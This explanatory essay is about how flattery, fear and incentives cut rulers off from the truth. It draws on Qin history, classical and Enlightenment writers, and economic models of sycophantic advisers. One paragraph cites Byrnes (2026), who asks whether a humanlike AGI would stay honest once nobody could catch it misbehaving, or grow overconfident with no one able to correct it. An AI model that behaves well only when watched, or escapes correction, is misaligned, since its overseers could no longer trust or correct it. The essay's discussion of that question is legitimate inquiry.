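# How flattery and fear cut rulers off from the truth, and whether a humanlike AGI would suffer the same

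## What does it mean for a ruler to be cut off from the truth?

Rulers are often badly informed when nobody can safely contradict them. Flatterers tell them what they want to hear, frightened officials keep quiet, and honest advisers leave or lose their posts. Political writers have described this pattern since at least the fourth century BC, and a Chinese case from 209 BC includes most of these elements.

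In the late summer of that year a minor officer named Chen She was taking convicts to the frontier when floods delayed him. The penalty for arriving late was death, so he turned the convicts into a rebel army, and within weeks many volunteers were joining. At the capital the Second Emperor of the Qin, the dynasty that had united China twelve years before, heard two accounts of the revolt. The prime minister, Li Si, wanted to send troops from the border against the rebels at once. The eunuch Zhao Gao, whose advice the emperor trusted, insisted that the rebels were only bandits and a small force would do. Zhao also persuaded the emperor that Li Si was scheming for the throne. The emperor jailed Li Si, had him executed and gave Zhao his job. By 207 the revolt was too big to hide, and Zhao, afraid that the emperor would find out how big it was, staged a coup in which the emperor killed himself.

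Eno (2010) retells this story in *The Qin Dynasty* from the *Shiji*, the history that Sima Qian and his father Sima Tan compiled about a century after the events. Tong (2021) argues in *Framing the Qin collapse* that the *Shiji* owes its consistent account of the dynasty's fall to rigorous editing of its sources. Such editing makes the scene rather weak evidence, though it is still a good illustration.

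### Four places where the truth gets lost

The emperor suffered from epistemic isolation, which occurs when accurate but unwelcome information no longer reaches a decision-maker or no longer influences them. A ruler who is wrong about something nobody knew is merely unlucky, but the Qin emperor's prime minister knew better.

A ruler can be ignorant of his own country without anyone having lied to him, because sometimes nobody gathers the truth. Chen She's revolt broke out in the east, far from the capital, and Eno notes that reports of its size were vague. The court had also been growing more isolated for some years. The Second Emperor's father, the First Emperor, came to believe that an enemy's black magic was keeping the herbs of immortality from him. He hid his whereabouts, moved about by walled roads and raised walkways, and let only a few ministers and eunuchs near him.

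The truth can also change on its way to the ruler. Zhao Gao called a revolt banditry, which made an emergency sound like a police matter, though he did not deny that there was fighting. This is flattery in the broad sense of telling someone what they want to hear, through praise, agreement or selective reporting, to gain something or to stay safe.

The people who would tell a ruler the truth may also be gone. In 212 BC the First Emperor's heir warned his father that harsh laws were making the state unpopular, and his father sent him to the northern border to supervise wall-building. Li Si, who was himself the critic at court in 208, had helped to silence earlier critics. At a banquet in 213 a scholar named Chunyu Yue criticised the emperor's policy and called the previous speaker, who had praised it, a toady. Li Si responded by proposing that anyone who cited the past to criticise the present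 should die along with his whole family, and the emperor made it law.

A ruler can also receive the truth and dismiss it. Li Si's warning reached the emperor in a strongly worded memorial, but by then Zhao had taught the emperor to hear anything from Li Si as the talk of a traitor. More scouts and faster couriers might have made the reports from the east less vague, but they would have done little for a man who had already decided that the people bringing bad news were his enemies.

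In practice, these failures reinforce each other. An official who has watched the emperor exile his own son for speaking up will choose his words carefully in his next report.

### Judgment and values

When people say that power corrupts, they may mean that it corrupts a ruler's judgment or that it corrupts a ruler's values. Corruption of judgment makes someone's beliefs less accurate or less well calibrated while their aims stay the same. (A well-calibrated person who is 90% sure of things is right about nine times in ten.) Corruption of values changes someone's aims for the worse. The two can look identical from outside. If a king takes too much grain from a province, the people there starve whether he did it because he wrongly believed the harvest was good or because he wanted them to starve.

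We can usually tell whether a bad decision came from a false belief or from the ruler's aims by asking whether the same ruler, with the same aims but accurate beliefs, would have decided differently. If so, the false belief was responsible. Otherwise, the trouble lies in the aims.

An imaginary king is thinking of invading his neighbour. Victory is worth 2 units to him, and defeat is worth −3, mostly because of the soldiers he would lose. If *p* is his chance of winning, invading beats staying at home when 2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 60%. His courtiers convince him that the chance is 90%, so he invades. An honest count of the enemy's garrisons would have put it at 30%. If he had believed that figure and nothing else about him had changed, he would have stayed at home, so his mistake was in judging his chance of winning.

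Now suppose that after twenty years on the throne he no longer cares much about dead soldiers, so he counts defeat as a loss of only 0.5. He will now invade if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20%. The courtiers are still deceiving him, but this no longer changes his decision, because he would invade even if he knew the chance was 30%. If he instead counted defeat as a loss of 2, he would want at least an even chance. He would be more callous than he used to be, but the truth would still have kept him at home. A ruler can be both deceived and callous, and the test identifies which fault a particular decision depended on.

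A ruler can be cut off from the truth even if his aims are bad. The Second Emperor went along with the slaughter of his own brothers, and his main aim was presumably to keep his throne, but he would still have acted differently had he known what was happening in the east. A ruler can also be cut off from the truth even if the better decision would have failed. On Eno's account, even the skill of the Qin generals prolonged the dynasty by only a few months.

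The test does not work for a ruler who prefers not to know. Suppose a general brings the king a sealed count of the garrisons, and the king, who can guess what it says, sends him away without reading it. With accurate beliefs the king would have stayed at home, so under the test his decision counts as a matter of judgment. But "the same aims with accurate beliefs" does not describe this king, because one of his aims was to avoid those beliefs, and giving him the true count would overrule that aim.

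It helps a little to ask what lay behind the refusal itself. A king made a mistake if he took the letter for routine grumbling, but he had a bad aim if he half suspected it was right and put his peace of mind first. Many real rulers probably could not have said which description fitted them, and historians are no better placed to say.

### From Xenophon to Acton

Xenophon's *Hiero* is an imagined conversation, set around 474 BC, between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse. Simonides supposes that a tyrant must at least enjoy what he hears, since everyone around him praises whatever he does and nobody insults him to his face. Hiero answers that he gets no pleasure from people's silence when he knows they think ill of him, or from praise he suspects is flattery. A ruler can't learn what people think from praise they would give whatever they thought. Hiero adds that people who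 serve out of fear imitate affection as closely as they can, and that those who plot against tyrants are most often those who make the greatest show of loving them.

Hiero also explains how a court loses its good people. The tyrant can recognise merit, but it frightens him. He fears that the brave might fight for their freedom, that the clever might plot against him, and that the multitude might want the just to lead them. Once he has quietly done away with such people, he can rely only on the unjust, the self-indulgent and the servile.

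Xenophon's Hiero knows that he can't tell what his courtiers think. In the terms above, his information is poor but his calibration is fine. However, he is a character in a dialogue by a man who never ruled a city, and it is unclear how many real tyrants saw their position so clearly.

Plutarch, writing some four to five hundred years later, gives a reason to doubt that they did. *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (an essay on telling a flatterer from a friend, translated by Frank Cole Babbitt in 1927) describes skilful flatterers of some standing who work their way into the confidence of the great. They succeed because self-love makes each person his own first and greatest flatterer, so he is glad to let in an outside witness who confirms what he already thinks of himself. A ruler would need a good deal of self-discipline to stay as suspicious of praise as Hiero. Plutarch's victim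 is also awkwardly similar to the king with the sealed letter, because his desires lead him into false beliefs.

According to Plutarch, the philosopher Carneades used to say that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except how to ride a horse. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse doesn't know who is a prince and throws anyone who cannot ride. The princes may be as able as other boys, but in everything except riding, people shield them from the failures they would need in order to learn.

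He also saw that courtiers who argue with a ruler can still be flatterers. King Ptolemy liked to pose as a man of learning, and his companions would dispute with him until midnight over an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them opposed him when he turned to cruelty. A clever flatterer criticizes the ruler on matters where it does not hurt. To judge whether a court is honest, a ruler or historian therefore needs to know whether people there disagree with the ruler about what he most wants to do, since disagreement on other matters reveals little.

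Another sign is how an adviser treats the ruler's other friends. Plutarch writes that a true friend always works to see that his friend has many friends. Cynthia Nazarian, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reads him as saying that flattery is most insidious when it poses as friendship while separating its target from real friendship. This fairly describes what Zhao Gao did to Li Si. Nazarian places Plutarch in a long tradition of advice to princes that continues with Erasmus and Machiavelli, who called flatterers a plague.

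Kant thinks that holding power itself damages a ruler's judgment, whereas in the accounts above the damage comes from other people, with some help from the ruler's vanity. In the *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace*, which he added to his essay on peace in 1796, he proposes that states armed for war should consult philosophers, but secretly, because a government that everyone presumes to be wise would find it humiliating to ask its own subjects for instruction. In practice the state need only let philosophers speak in public, and listen. Kant thinks it neither likely nor desirable that philosophers should become kings, as Plato wanted, "since the possession of power inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason." On this view, choosing a wiser ruler would not help, because holding office would corrupt that ruler's judgment too.

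Kant says very little about how this happens. His closest remark is about lawyers, who carry both the scales of right and the sword of justice and are tempted to throw the sword onto the scales when the scales don't tip the way they want. People who can settle a question by force have less need to think it through. He does have a reply to Hiero's fear of clever men, which is that philosophers are by nature incapable of plotting, so a ruler can safely let them speak.

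Some readers, including Hannah Arendt, have taken Kant's whole article as a joke. Zhao (2025), in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*, agrees that it is ironic but defends a serious reading, in which rulers lack free judgment, need others to supply it, and have enough selfish reasons to allow it. The serious reading seems right, because the article's practical request, that governments let philosophers speak freely, makes sense without the irony. But Kant offers no evidence that power "inevitably" corrupts judgment.

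Mill supplies the mechanism that Kant left out in *On Liberty* (1859). He observes that everyone admits to being fallible, but hardly anyone takes precautions against it. Absolute princes, and others used to unlimited deference, usually feel completely confident in their opinions on nearly all subjects. People who are sometimes contradicted place the same boundless trust in whatever their party, sect or class believes, but they hold their private opinions more loosely because others have corrected them.

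Mill's explanation is that people should rely on human judgment only when the means of correcting it are "kept constantly at hand," because its one real strength is that it can be corrected. Experience is not enough by itself, because very few facts are clear until people argue about what they mean. If that is right, good judgment needs constant upkeep, and a capable ruler who lost his critics would judge worse even if his intelligence and aims stayed the same. He would not notice the decline, because he would have lost the people who might have pointed it out. Mill's princes are sure of themselves, unlike Hiero, who knew that he was cut off from the truth.

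Kant and Mill disagree about what corrupts a ruler's judgment. Kant thinks power itself does, so a ruler who listens to philosophers relies on them for judgment he no longer has. Mill blames deference, which tends to come with power but can be separated from it, so a powerful ruler whom people still contradict could keep his judgment. Mill thinks such a person has earned confidence in his own judgment, because he has heard the objections to it. Both men argue from general observation and count no cases.

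The best-known sentence on the subject, Lord Acton's "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", is about rulers' crimes, and Acton does not suggest that any of the rulers he names was misinformed. Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote it in April 1887 in a letter to another historian, Mandell Creighton, which survives in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Creighton had argued that historians should not look down on people in authority from a height of moral rectitude. Acton objected to judging popes and kings more gently than other men. His examples are the popes who built the Inquisition, Elizabeth asking a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III ordering the destruction of a clan, and he says he would hang them higher than Haman. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text carried by the online library Eliohs, points out that the remark could just as well be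 used to excuse a powerful man, though Acton gives it as the reason for making no allowances.

Acton goes further in the maxims for historians that accompany the letter, where he says that sin is more widespread, and unconscious error less influential, than historians usually say. So he had considered something like the distinction between values and judgment, and put more weight on values. Misreading a war is a failure of judgment, so anyone who quotes Acton to explain why a dictator did it is relying on an argument from Kant or Mill.

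The same question now comes up about machines. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) asks whether an AGI built with humanlike social drives would go wrong as people with unchecked power do, or stay "pretty sane and humble", as he thinks Lee Kuan Yew did through thirty years of power in Singapore. Byrnes is mainly worried about whether such a machine would stay honest and kind once nobody could catch it misbehaving, but it might do so and still end up like Mill's princes, with good aims and nobody able to tell it that it was wrong.

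## Why do advisers tell rulers what they want to hear?

Xenophon's Hiero blamed flattery on fear, and Plutarch blamed it largely on the listener's vanity. Both were right about some courts. But even a fairly brave adviser may shade the truth for a ruler who isn't vain and would much rather hear it, as long as the ruler hands out rewards and has trouble checking what people tell him. This is true of nearly all rulers and many managers.

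### Guessing what the boss thinks

Suppose a boss asks an engineer to work out the right value for some part of a design. He would like to pay her for working carefully, but he can't see how hard she is thinking, and he may never learn the right answer. He can only compare her report with his own rough estimate. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Canice Prendergast (1993) showed that employees in this position will want to conform to their supervisor's opinion, and that this wish comes from the firm's need to make them work.

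*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a model in which a boss pays an engineer more the closer her report on a design comes to his own estimate. This rewards care up to a point. Because both figures track the same truth, a careful measurement will usually be closer to the boss's estimate than a lazy guess. But the engineer can get even closer by finding out what the boss thinks, and he learns nothing about the design from any effort she spends on that.

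Say she measures 40 and then gets a hint that the boss believes 60. Even if she were honest, she would move her estimate somewhat towards 60, because the boss may know something she doesn't. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, make this point about subordinates in general. An instruction contains information, and a sensible person can't ignore it just because her own evidence disagrees. So some agreement with the boss is good reasoning, and we need to separate it from the agreement that she is paid for.

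A simplified version with invented numbers does this. Let *S* be her measurement and *H* the hint, and let *v* stand for the average squared error of each source: 100 for her measurement of the true value, 300 for the boss's estimate of it, and 100 for the hint as a guide to the boss's estimate. If the errors are independent and she has nothing else to go on, her best estimate of the true value is

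*S* + (*H* − *S*) × *v*(measurement) / *v*(all three added) = 40 + 20 × 100/500 = 44.

If her pay falls with the squared gap between her report and the boss's estimate, though, she should report her best guess of what the boss believes, which is

*S* + (*H* − *S*) × [*v*(measurement) + *v*(boss)] / *v*(all three added) = 40 + 20 × 400/500 = 56.

An engineer who reports honestly says 44, while one paid to match the boss's view says 56. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the boss's error of 300, so the less the boss knows, the further the engineer's pay pulls her report from the truth. If she had no hint of the boss's view, her best guess of it would be her own measurement, and she would report 40.

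If the boss really believes 60 and she gives him her unadjusted measurement of 40, he should settle on 45, since her figure deserves three times the weight of his. If she reports 56 and he takes it for an independent measurement, he settles on 57, which is 12 points higher. He will probably also be more confident than before, because someone else seems to have checked his figure and got a similar result.

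In Prendergast's model, nobody is frightened, and the boss wants an accurate number rather than agreement. His way of getting one looks reasonable. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers still have reason to be honest, and that the pull towards conformity also tends to centralise decisions. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, find a similar problem among supervisors. Firms that monitor supervisors' decisions directly risk creating yes-men, so they make pay less sensitive to performance and hand out rewards by bureaucratic procedure, even though everyone knows the procedure is inefficient.

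Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to Prendergast's model. A boss who understood the model would hide his opinion as long as possible and keep his employees from comparing notes. Real bosses with yes-men do the opposite and let everyone know what they think. The post suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or may have bosses of their own who think poorly of a manager whose staff disagree with him. It extends the second explanation to chief executives, who must impress investors and customers. An absolute ruler answers to nobody, but he is in much the same position if he needs his generals to think him in command. The model explains why subordinates slant their reports better than it explains why rulers reveal their opinions.

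Disagreement doesn't prove honesty either, as Plutarch observed of Ptolemy's court. Kim and Ryu add another motive for disagreeing. When only the subordinate knows how accurate his information is, he may become a "no-man", defying an instruction so that others think he is capable.

Prendergast's worker doesn't care what the boss decides, but political advisers usually do. *Advice and Competence* (2025) gives the example of an American ambassador who knows a lot about corruption in the country where he serves. His superiors suddenly want to hear about it, and he suspects they are looking for something to use against one of the president's political rivals. He cares more about democracy in that country, so he keeps what he knows to himself and accepts that he may lose his post. Promising him that he could speak safely wouldn't help, because he is already taking a risk by keeping quiet.

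### A plan that will probably work

In Prendergast's model the boss never learns the right answer, so he can't reward the advisers who turn out to be right. Axelrod and Page show in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026) that such rewards can fail to improve matters even when the boss does learn the answer and the rewards for good advice equal the punishments for bad advice.

Some plans will more likely than not turn out well but do harm on average, because their rare disasters are so severe. Axelrod and Page call an adviser who supports such a plan, while expecting it to do harm on average, a rational sycophant.

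Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of making the country better off by 1 and a 10% chance of making it worse off by 20. The ruler gives an adviser 1 for being right and takes away 1 for being wrong. He will go ahead with the plan whatever any single adviser recommends.

| | Chance | Country | Adviser in favour | Adviser against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan succeeds | 90% | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Plan fails | 10% | −20 | −1 | +1 |
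| Average | | −1.1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

An adviser who understands the plan perfectly knows that it will leave the country worse off by 1.1 on average and that he will gain 0.8 by supporting it. If he opposes it, he gives better advice but can expect to lose 0.8.

The size of the disaster does not affect what the adviser gains or loses. He gains by supporting any plan with a better than even chance of success, but the country gains only if that chance is above 20/21, or about 95%. Between 50% and 95%, an adviser who cares only about his career will recommend a plan he knows is bad. If the country stood to lose 200 instead of 20, the plan would need a 99.5% chance of success to be worth trying, but the adviser would still support it at anything above 50%.

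If the ruler punished failure twenty times as hard as he rewarded success, the adviser's average payoff would be −1.1, the same as the country's. But to set that penalty, the ruler has to know how bad the disaster might be, and he relies on his advisers to tell him that.

He learns from experience only slowly. Five such plans lose the country 5.5 on average, but there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59) that all five succeed and the ruler promotes the people who urged them on him.

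He can't learn much from successes either. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that his advisers are bringing him plans with a 90% chance of success or a 99% chance. The better plans would be well worth having, and they would succeed five times in a row 95% of the time. But after five successes in a row, he should be only about 62% confident that he is getting them. He would need 31 in a row to be 95% confident. Axelrod and Page say that the danger is greatest with long-tailed distributions, where extreme outcomes are rare but enormous, because any one outcome reveals so little about the rest. A leader may be unable to tell rational sycophancy from wise counsel even after seeing the result, and so the sycophants gain influence.

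*Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), from the Ford School of Public Policy, describes Axelrod and Page's remedies. Their main one is for leaders to judge advisers by the depth and coherence of what they say, instead of rewarding and punishing them by results. They also recommend formal procedures that make everyone consider the worst case, and a change of culture so that advisers are inclined to be honest. They admit that the main remedy is hard to follow, since leaders can't help rewarding someone whose advice turned out well.

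A leader who judges arguments by their depth and coherence will probably find an argument more coherent when it reaches the conclusion he would have reached. Rewarding good reasoning therefore encourages advisers to reason as he does, which puts him back in the position of Prendergast's boss. If he rewards results instead, he encourages them to support gambles. The worst-case procedure looks like the most promising remedy, because the leader asks directly for the number that advisers' incentives lead them to leave out.

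The model shows that a council of intelligent, well-informed and unafraid people can unanimously recommend a disaster, but it doesn't show how often rational sycophancy occurs. Axelrod and Page suggest that advisers' incentives may have made it rational to support the decisions behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Vietnam War and General Motors' retention of a flawed ignition switch. Axelrod also thinks it likely that sycophancy fed the Russian and American presidents' optimism about attacking Ukraine and Iran. But an adviser who sincerely expected a plan to do good was mistaken rather than sycophantic. To tell the difference, a historian would need some record of the adviser's private expectations, and a sycophant has little reason to leave one.

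### Rivals bidding up praise

Both of these models work with a single adviser. Most rulers have many advisers who compete with each other, and that competition can produce a lot of flattery that nobody wants.

The political scientist Xavier Marquez calls this flattery inflation, a phrase he found in Aloys Winterling's biography of the Roman emperor Caligula. In *Flattery Inflation* (2011), on his blog Abandoned Footnotes, Marquez explains that the early emperors had far more soldiers and money than any of the 600 or so senators, but in social standing the emperor was supposedly just the first citizen. The senators as a group liked it that way, but each could get ahead by showing special loyalty, either by informing on colleagues or by praising the emperor more than the others did.

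Any senator could propose some extravagant honour for the emperor, in the hope of an office or a good marriage, and the rest could not safely vote against it. Senators also kept their old custom of calling on friends and patrons in the morning, and a man's standing depended partly on how many callers he had. No senator dared to stay away from the emperor's house, so hundreds of them jostled there each day and pretended to be his friends. By exalting the emperor, the senators lowered their own standing relative to his. Marquez compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's attempt to gain a little leaves the whole group worse off.

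It also left the emperor less well informed. Suppose half of the 600 senators are loyal. If 200 of the loyal ones and 50 of the disloyal ones propose honours for him, then 80% of the proposers are loyal, so a proposal is useful evidence of loyalty. Once all 600 support every honour, he can't use their support to judge who is loyal. A senator who wants the emperor to notice him now has to propose something grander, and the others soon have to match it.

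A ruler can dislike flattery and still be unable to stop it. Tiberius, the second Roman emperor, apparently detested it. He forbade the Senate to declare certain honours and eventually moved to Capri for good, but Marquez compares the bans to price controls, which are similarly ineffective. His predecessor, Augustus, had done better by living modestly and hinting at what he wanted, so that senators could make the decision he preferred while appearing to decide freely. When senators told Tiberius's successor, Caligula, that he was like a god, he took them literally and made them worship him. Marquez thinks Caligula did this partly to humiliate the aristocracy and so depend on it less.

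Flatterers may also want something ordinary. In a later post on Abandoned Footnotes, Marquez draws on the historian Malte Rolf's account of how Soviet towns and institutes in the 1930s kept asking to be renamed after party leaders. One university wanted to take the name of Lazar Kaganovich, a member of Stalin's circle, partly to get money for a new dormitory. The party committee in Voronezh tried to bring Kaganovich to a festival in his honour because its own position was in danger. Eventually almost every institution bore some leader's name, so the names no longer distinguished anyone, but going without one had become nearly impossible.

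Political scientists disagree somewhat about whether a ruler can learn anything from extravagant praise. Marquez, writing for Good Authority, says that rulers usually can't, and quotes Mao's warning to Ho Chi Minh in 1966 that "the more they praise you, the less you can trust them." But he allows an exception where people look down on flattery. There, a man who grovels in public damages his reputation with everyone else, and his willingness to do so is some evidence that he has tied his future to the leader's. *Flattery inflation* (Farrell, 2025) uses the same argument to explain why the praise becomes so absurd, as when North Korean officials claimed that Kim Jong-il had mastered teleportation. Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel have built a formal model on this idea, in which a leader uses reputation-damaging flattery to screen his followers. Marquez discusses their model on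 Abandoned Footnotes.

The two views fit together fairly well. Grovelling is a sacrifice only while most people refuse to do it, so each new form of it signals loyalty for a time and then stops working. Even while it works, the ruler learns only who will stand by him, and nothing about the harvest or the enemy's garrisons. If anything, he has reason to distrust the reports of an official who will swear that his leader can teleport, because that official has shown that he will say whatever he needs to.

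In more open settings, leaders who are seen to do favours for flatterers risk looking naive. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports this result from seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. That risk should restrain a manager or a prime minister who needs the respect of onlookers, but it will restrain a dictator much less, because the onlookers flatter him too.

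### Which officials flatter

If officials flatter in response to incentives, those who depend most on the ruler should flatter him most. Baturo, Khokhlov and Tolstrup (2025), in *Playing the Sycophant Card*, tested this on thousands of speeches by Russian regional governors under Vladimir Putin and by senior Soviet officials under Stalin, from 1924 to 1953. They measured sycophancy by the words each speaker used to refer to the leader and his policies.

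In *Putin's 'yes men'*, a summary of the results for general readers, Baturo reports that governors flattered more when their reappointment was approaching and when their regions were economically weak. They overpraised Putin and copied his rhetoric, including his preoccupation with Ukraine. Officials with other career options flattered less. Sycophantic officials generally stayed in office longer and were more likely to be promoted.

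All of this is what we would expect from people weighing risks and benefits. But Baturo and his colleagues were surprised by how much officials differed in their flattery, even during the Great Terror of 1937–38, when Stalin had enormous numbers of people shot. If flattery helps officials, it is odd that some hold back. Baturo suggests that lying makes people uncomfortable even under a dictatorship, and that some mind it more than others, so only extreme repression makes nearly everybody flatter the ruler. He says this needs more research, possibly experiments.

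The study is limited as evidence about whether rulers are cut off from the truth. The link between flattery and promotion might exist because officials who were already in favour felt warmer towards the leader, or because the flatterers were also delivering votes. The speeches were also public, so a governor could praise Putin on television and then send Moscow an accurate account of his region's finances. Baturo says the study can't confirm or reject the idea that yes-men contributed to the invasion of Ukraine. But it does give good reason to think that officials flatter a ruler more because they depend on him than because they admire him.

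Heavy flattery may not serve the regime. In *Excessive Loyalism and Russian Regional Governors*, Libman and Heckenthaler (2023) examine how governors handled the unpopular 2018 pension reform. They argue that loyal officials' behaviour is an important problem for many authoritarian governments, alongside the more familiar one of opposition.

### What punishment adds

An honest adviser risks losing a promotion to a rival. A ruler with unchecked power can also imprison or kill him, and this threat changes the behaviour even of advisers who don't want promotion and wish the ruler well.

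Suppose a minister is fond of his king and believes the king's next war will be a disaster. Stopping the war would be worth 10 to him. If he speaks up and the king doesn't listen, he will fall out of favour, a loss of 1. He should speak if the chance *q* that the king listens satisfies 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* above about 9%, so even a stubborn king will hear from him. If the penalty for an unwelcome warning is instead prison, a loss of 50, the condition becomes 10*q* > 50(1 − *q*), and the minister will keep quiet unless he is at least 83% sure of persuading the king. He is just as loyal and knows just as much about the war, but the king will now hear only the warnings he was very likely to accept anyway.

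Keeping quiet is also hard to punish. A king knows who warned him, but if the war goes badly, he usually can't prove that a particular minister saw it coming and said nothing. Silence is safe only when the news is bad, since everyone can see who fails to join in the praise. An official is therefore safest if he praises the ruler loudly and keeps his doubts to himself. Marquez, speaking to Victoria University of Wellington, mentions the "stormy and prolonged applause" that Soviet transcripts recorded after speeches, which went on because nobody wanted to be the first to stop clapping.

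Even mentioning doubts to a colleague is dangerous. In Rome an informer could gain by persuading the emperor that another senator was plotting, and the courts executed people convicted of treason and confiscated their property. The danger grew under Tiberius because he made his wishes so unclear that senators kept guessing them wrong, and every wrong guess gave somebody a chance to denounce them. Marquez adds that as denunciations increased, real conspirators had less to lose, so the informing made the emperor less safe too.

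When several ministers share a fear about a war, each can hope that another will take the risk of saying so. If the king then asks each of them for objections, he will hear none. Each minister will notice the others' silence and may begin to wonder whether he alone has doubts.

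## Why do rulers surround themselves with such people?

Most rulers choose their own advisers, so a ruler with a court full of flatterers and mediocrities has usually helped to create it. Xenophon's Hiero admitted that tyrants get rid of clever men for fear of what they might plot. But a clever man can also warn a ruler about other people's plots, and a tyrant needs such warnings more than most. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have tried to work out when a ruler does better without clever men.

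Their first model, "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), deals with the loyalty-competence trade-off, the ruler's choice between able advisers who could betray him and mediocre ones who are safer. Sonin summed it up in The Moscow Times in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013): competent subordinates tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides.

A dull vizier may be safer for a ruler than a shrewd one, even if clever people are no less faithful by nature. Both might be willing to desert a ruler who was about to fall, but the shrewd one will know when the moment has come, while the dull one will probably miss it and go on serving.

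### When betrayal pays

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) turn this idea into a theory of how dictatorships decay, which they call degenerate autocracy.

A ruler faces a challenger. With probability *q* the ruler is vulnerable, meaning that the challenger could topple him, but he can't tell whether he is. He can adopt a safe policy, which leaves him somewhat worse off but keeps him in office either way, or a risky one, which doesn't have that drawback but brings him down if he is vulnerable. To help him choose, an adviser gets a signal about whether he is vulnerable. The signal is right with probability θ, which runs from one half (no better than a coin toss) to one (never wrong). The ruler can hire an adviser of any accuracy.

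If the signal is reassuring, the adviser has no reason to lie. If it is alarming, he can pass the warning on, and then the ruler plays safe, survives and pays him a wage *w*. Or he can betray the ruler by telling him, as a flatterer would, that all is well, and the ruler will choose the risky policy. If the alarm was real, the ruler falls and the challenger gives the adviser a reward *R*. If it was false, the ruler survives, finds out about the lie and inflicts a punishment π. The adviser knows how big his reward would be, but the ruler doesn't.

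The adviser gains by lying if

*R* > *w* + (*w* + π) × (1 − *q*)(1 − θ) / (*q*θ).

The fraction is the odds that the alarm is false. It is zero for an adviser who is never wrong, so any reward bigger than his wage is enough to make him betray the ruler. A less accurate adviser runs the risk that the ruler will survive and punish him, so he wants a bigger reward.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the ruler's choice. Suppose he is vulnerable 20% of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. An adviser who is never wrong will betray him for anything over 1. One who is right 80% of the time will spot 16 of the 20 real dangers in every 100 challenges, and will also get 16 false alarms in the other 80. Any alarm he gets is as likely to be false as true, and the formula says he will stay loyal unless the reward is above 11. Say the ruler puts the chance of a reward above 1 at 35%,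 and the chance of one above 11 at one in sixteen. On average, 100 challenges then go like this:

| | Adviser always right | Adviser right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler falls because the adviser lied | 7 | 1 |
| Ruler falls because the adviser missed the danger | 0 | 4 |
| Ruler plays safe when he needed to | 13 | 15 |
| Ruler plays safe needlessly | 0 | 15 |

Suppose the ruler counts each use of the safe policy as a loss of 1. If losing office means a comfortable exile, he might count that as a loss of 6. Over the 100 challenges, his total loss is then 7 × 6 + 13 = 55 with the accurate adviser and 5 × 6 + 30 = 60 with the weaker one, so he hires the accurate one. If losing office means execution and he counts it as a loss of 12, the totals are 97 and 90, and he hires the weaker one. (With no adviser, he would do best to play safe every time, for a total loss of 100.) He knows the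 weaker adviser is often wrong, but prefers him because an adviser who can't tell when the ruler is in danger can't sell that knowledge.

### How killing rivals makes the advice worse

A fallen ruler's fate depends partly on what he did in power. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the winner of each struggle decides whether to kill the loser. Killing the loser gives the winner some peace, because a new challenger may take a while to appear. But it also gives him a reputation for killing rivals. If he later loses power, the next ruler will want him dead, because he would probably kill again if he regained it.

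So a ruler who kills a rival stands to lose more if he falls, 12 instead of 6 in the example. He then replaces his accurate adviser with a more loyal but less accurate one, and his policies get worse. He also has no clean reputation left to protect, so he keeps killing the rivals he defeats.

This cycle is always possible but not inevitable. If everyone expects winners to kill losers, no winner gains by showing mercy. But winners may spare losers because they hope for the same treatment later. Egorov and Sonin find that this restraint survives under a wider range of conditions when execution is a worse fate and when killing rivals does less to prevent new challenges. They point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. A ruler who might be back in a few years has less to fear from losing and can risk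 having abler advisers.

Egorov and Sonin predict that a new dictator may start out with brilliant people around him and govern well. If he lasts long enough to feel his power slipping, he replaces them with loyal people, and bad decisions follow. They see this in Vladimir Putin, who has given high posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Francisco Franco seems to be an exception, because he brought in capable economic reformers in 1957–59, well into his rule. But he did so after a steep fall in repression.

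In the equations, however, time in office alone doesn't make a ruler's advisers worse. They get worse when he kills a rival or faces one who has killed. Where every ruler expects execution from the start, advisers are poor from his first day. A long-serving ruler should therefore still have good advisers if he has never killed a rival and his rivals haven't killed anyone either. This prediction is more specific than the general claim that dictators get worse with age, and probably better to test.

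For simplicity, the model assumes that each adviser serves for one period, so nobody can earn trust over a career. It also assumes that ability is unrelated to sympathy for the opposition, although Egorov and Sonin note that the effect would be stronger if abler people were more sympathetic. They treat a ruler's reputation as either clean or bloody. When they give the ruler two advisers instead of one, they find that betrayal becomes harder to coordinate and he can hire abler people, but he still chooses less able ones when the stakes are higher.

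The most important assumption may be that the wage is fixed. In the example, a wage of 11 would make the accurate adviser as reluctant to lie as the weaker one, and a rich ruler might think that worth paying.

Another problem is that the model describes a jumpy, wasteful ruler better than one who sends his army towards Kyiv, though it is supposed to explain such wars. The ruler makes 20 mistakes per 100 challenges with the weaker adviser and 7 with the accurate one. But 15 of the 20 are needless precautions, and he is overthrown less often with the weaker adviser. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. A weak adviser leads the ruler to take more precautions, so the ruler would hire him only if that made an overthrow less likely.

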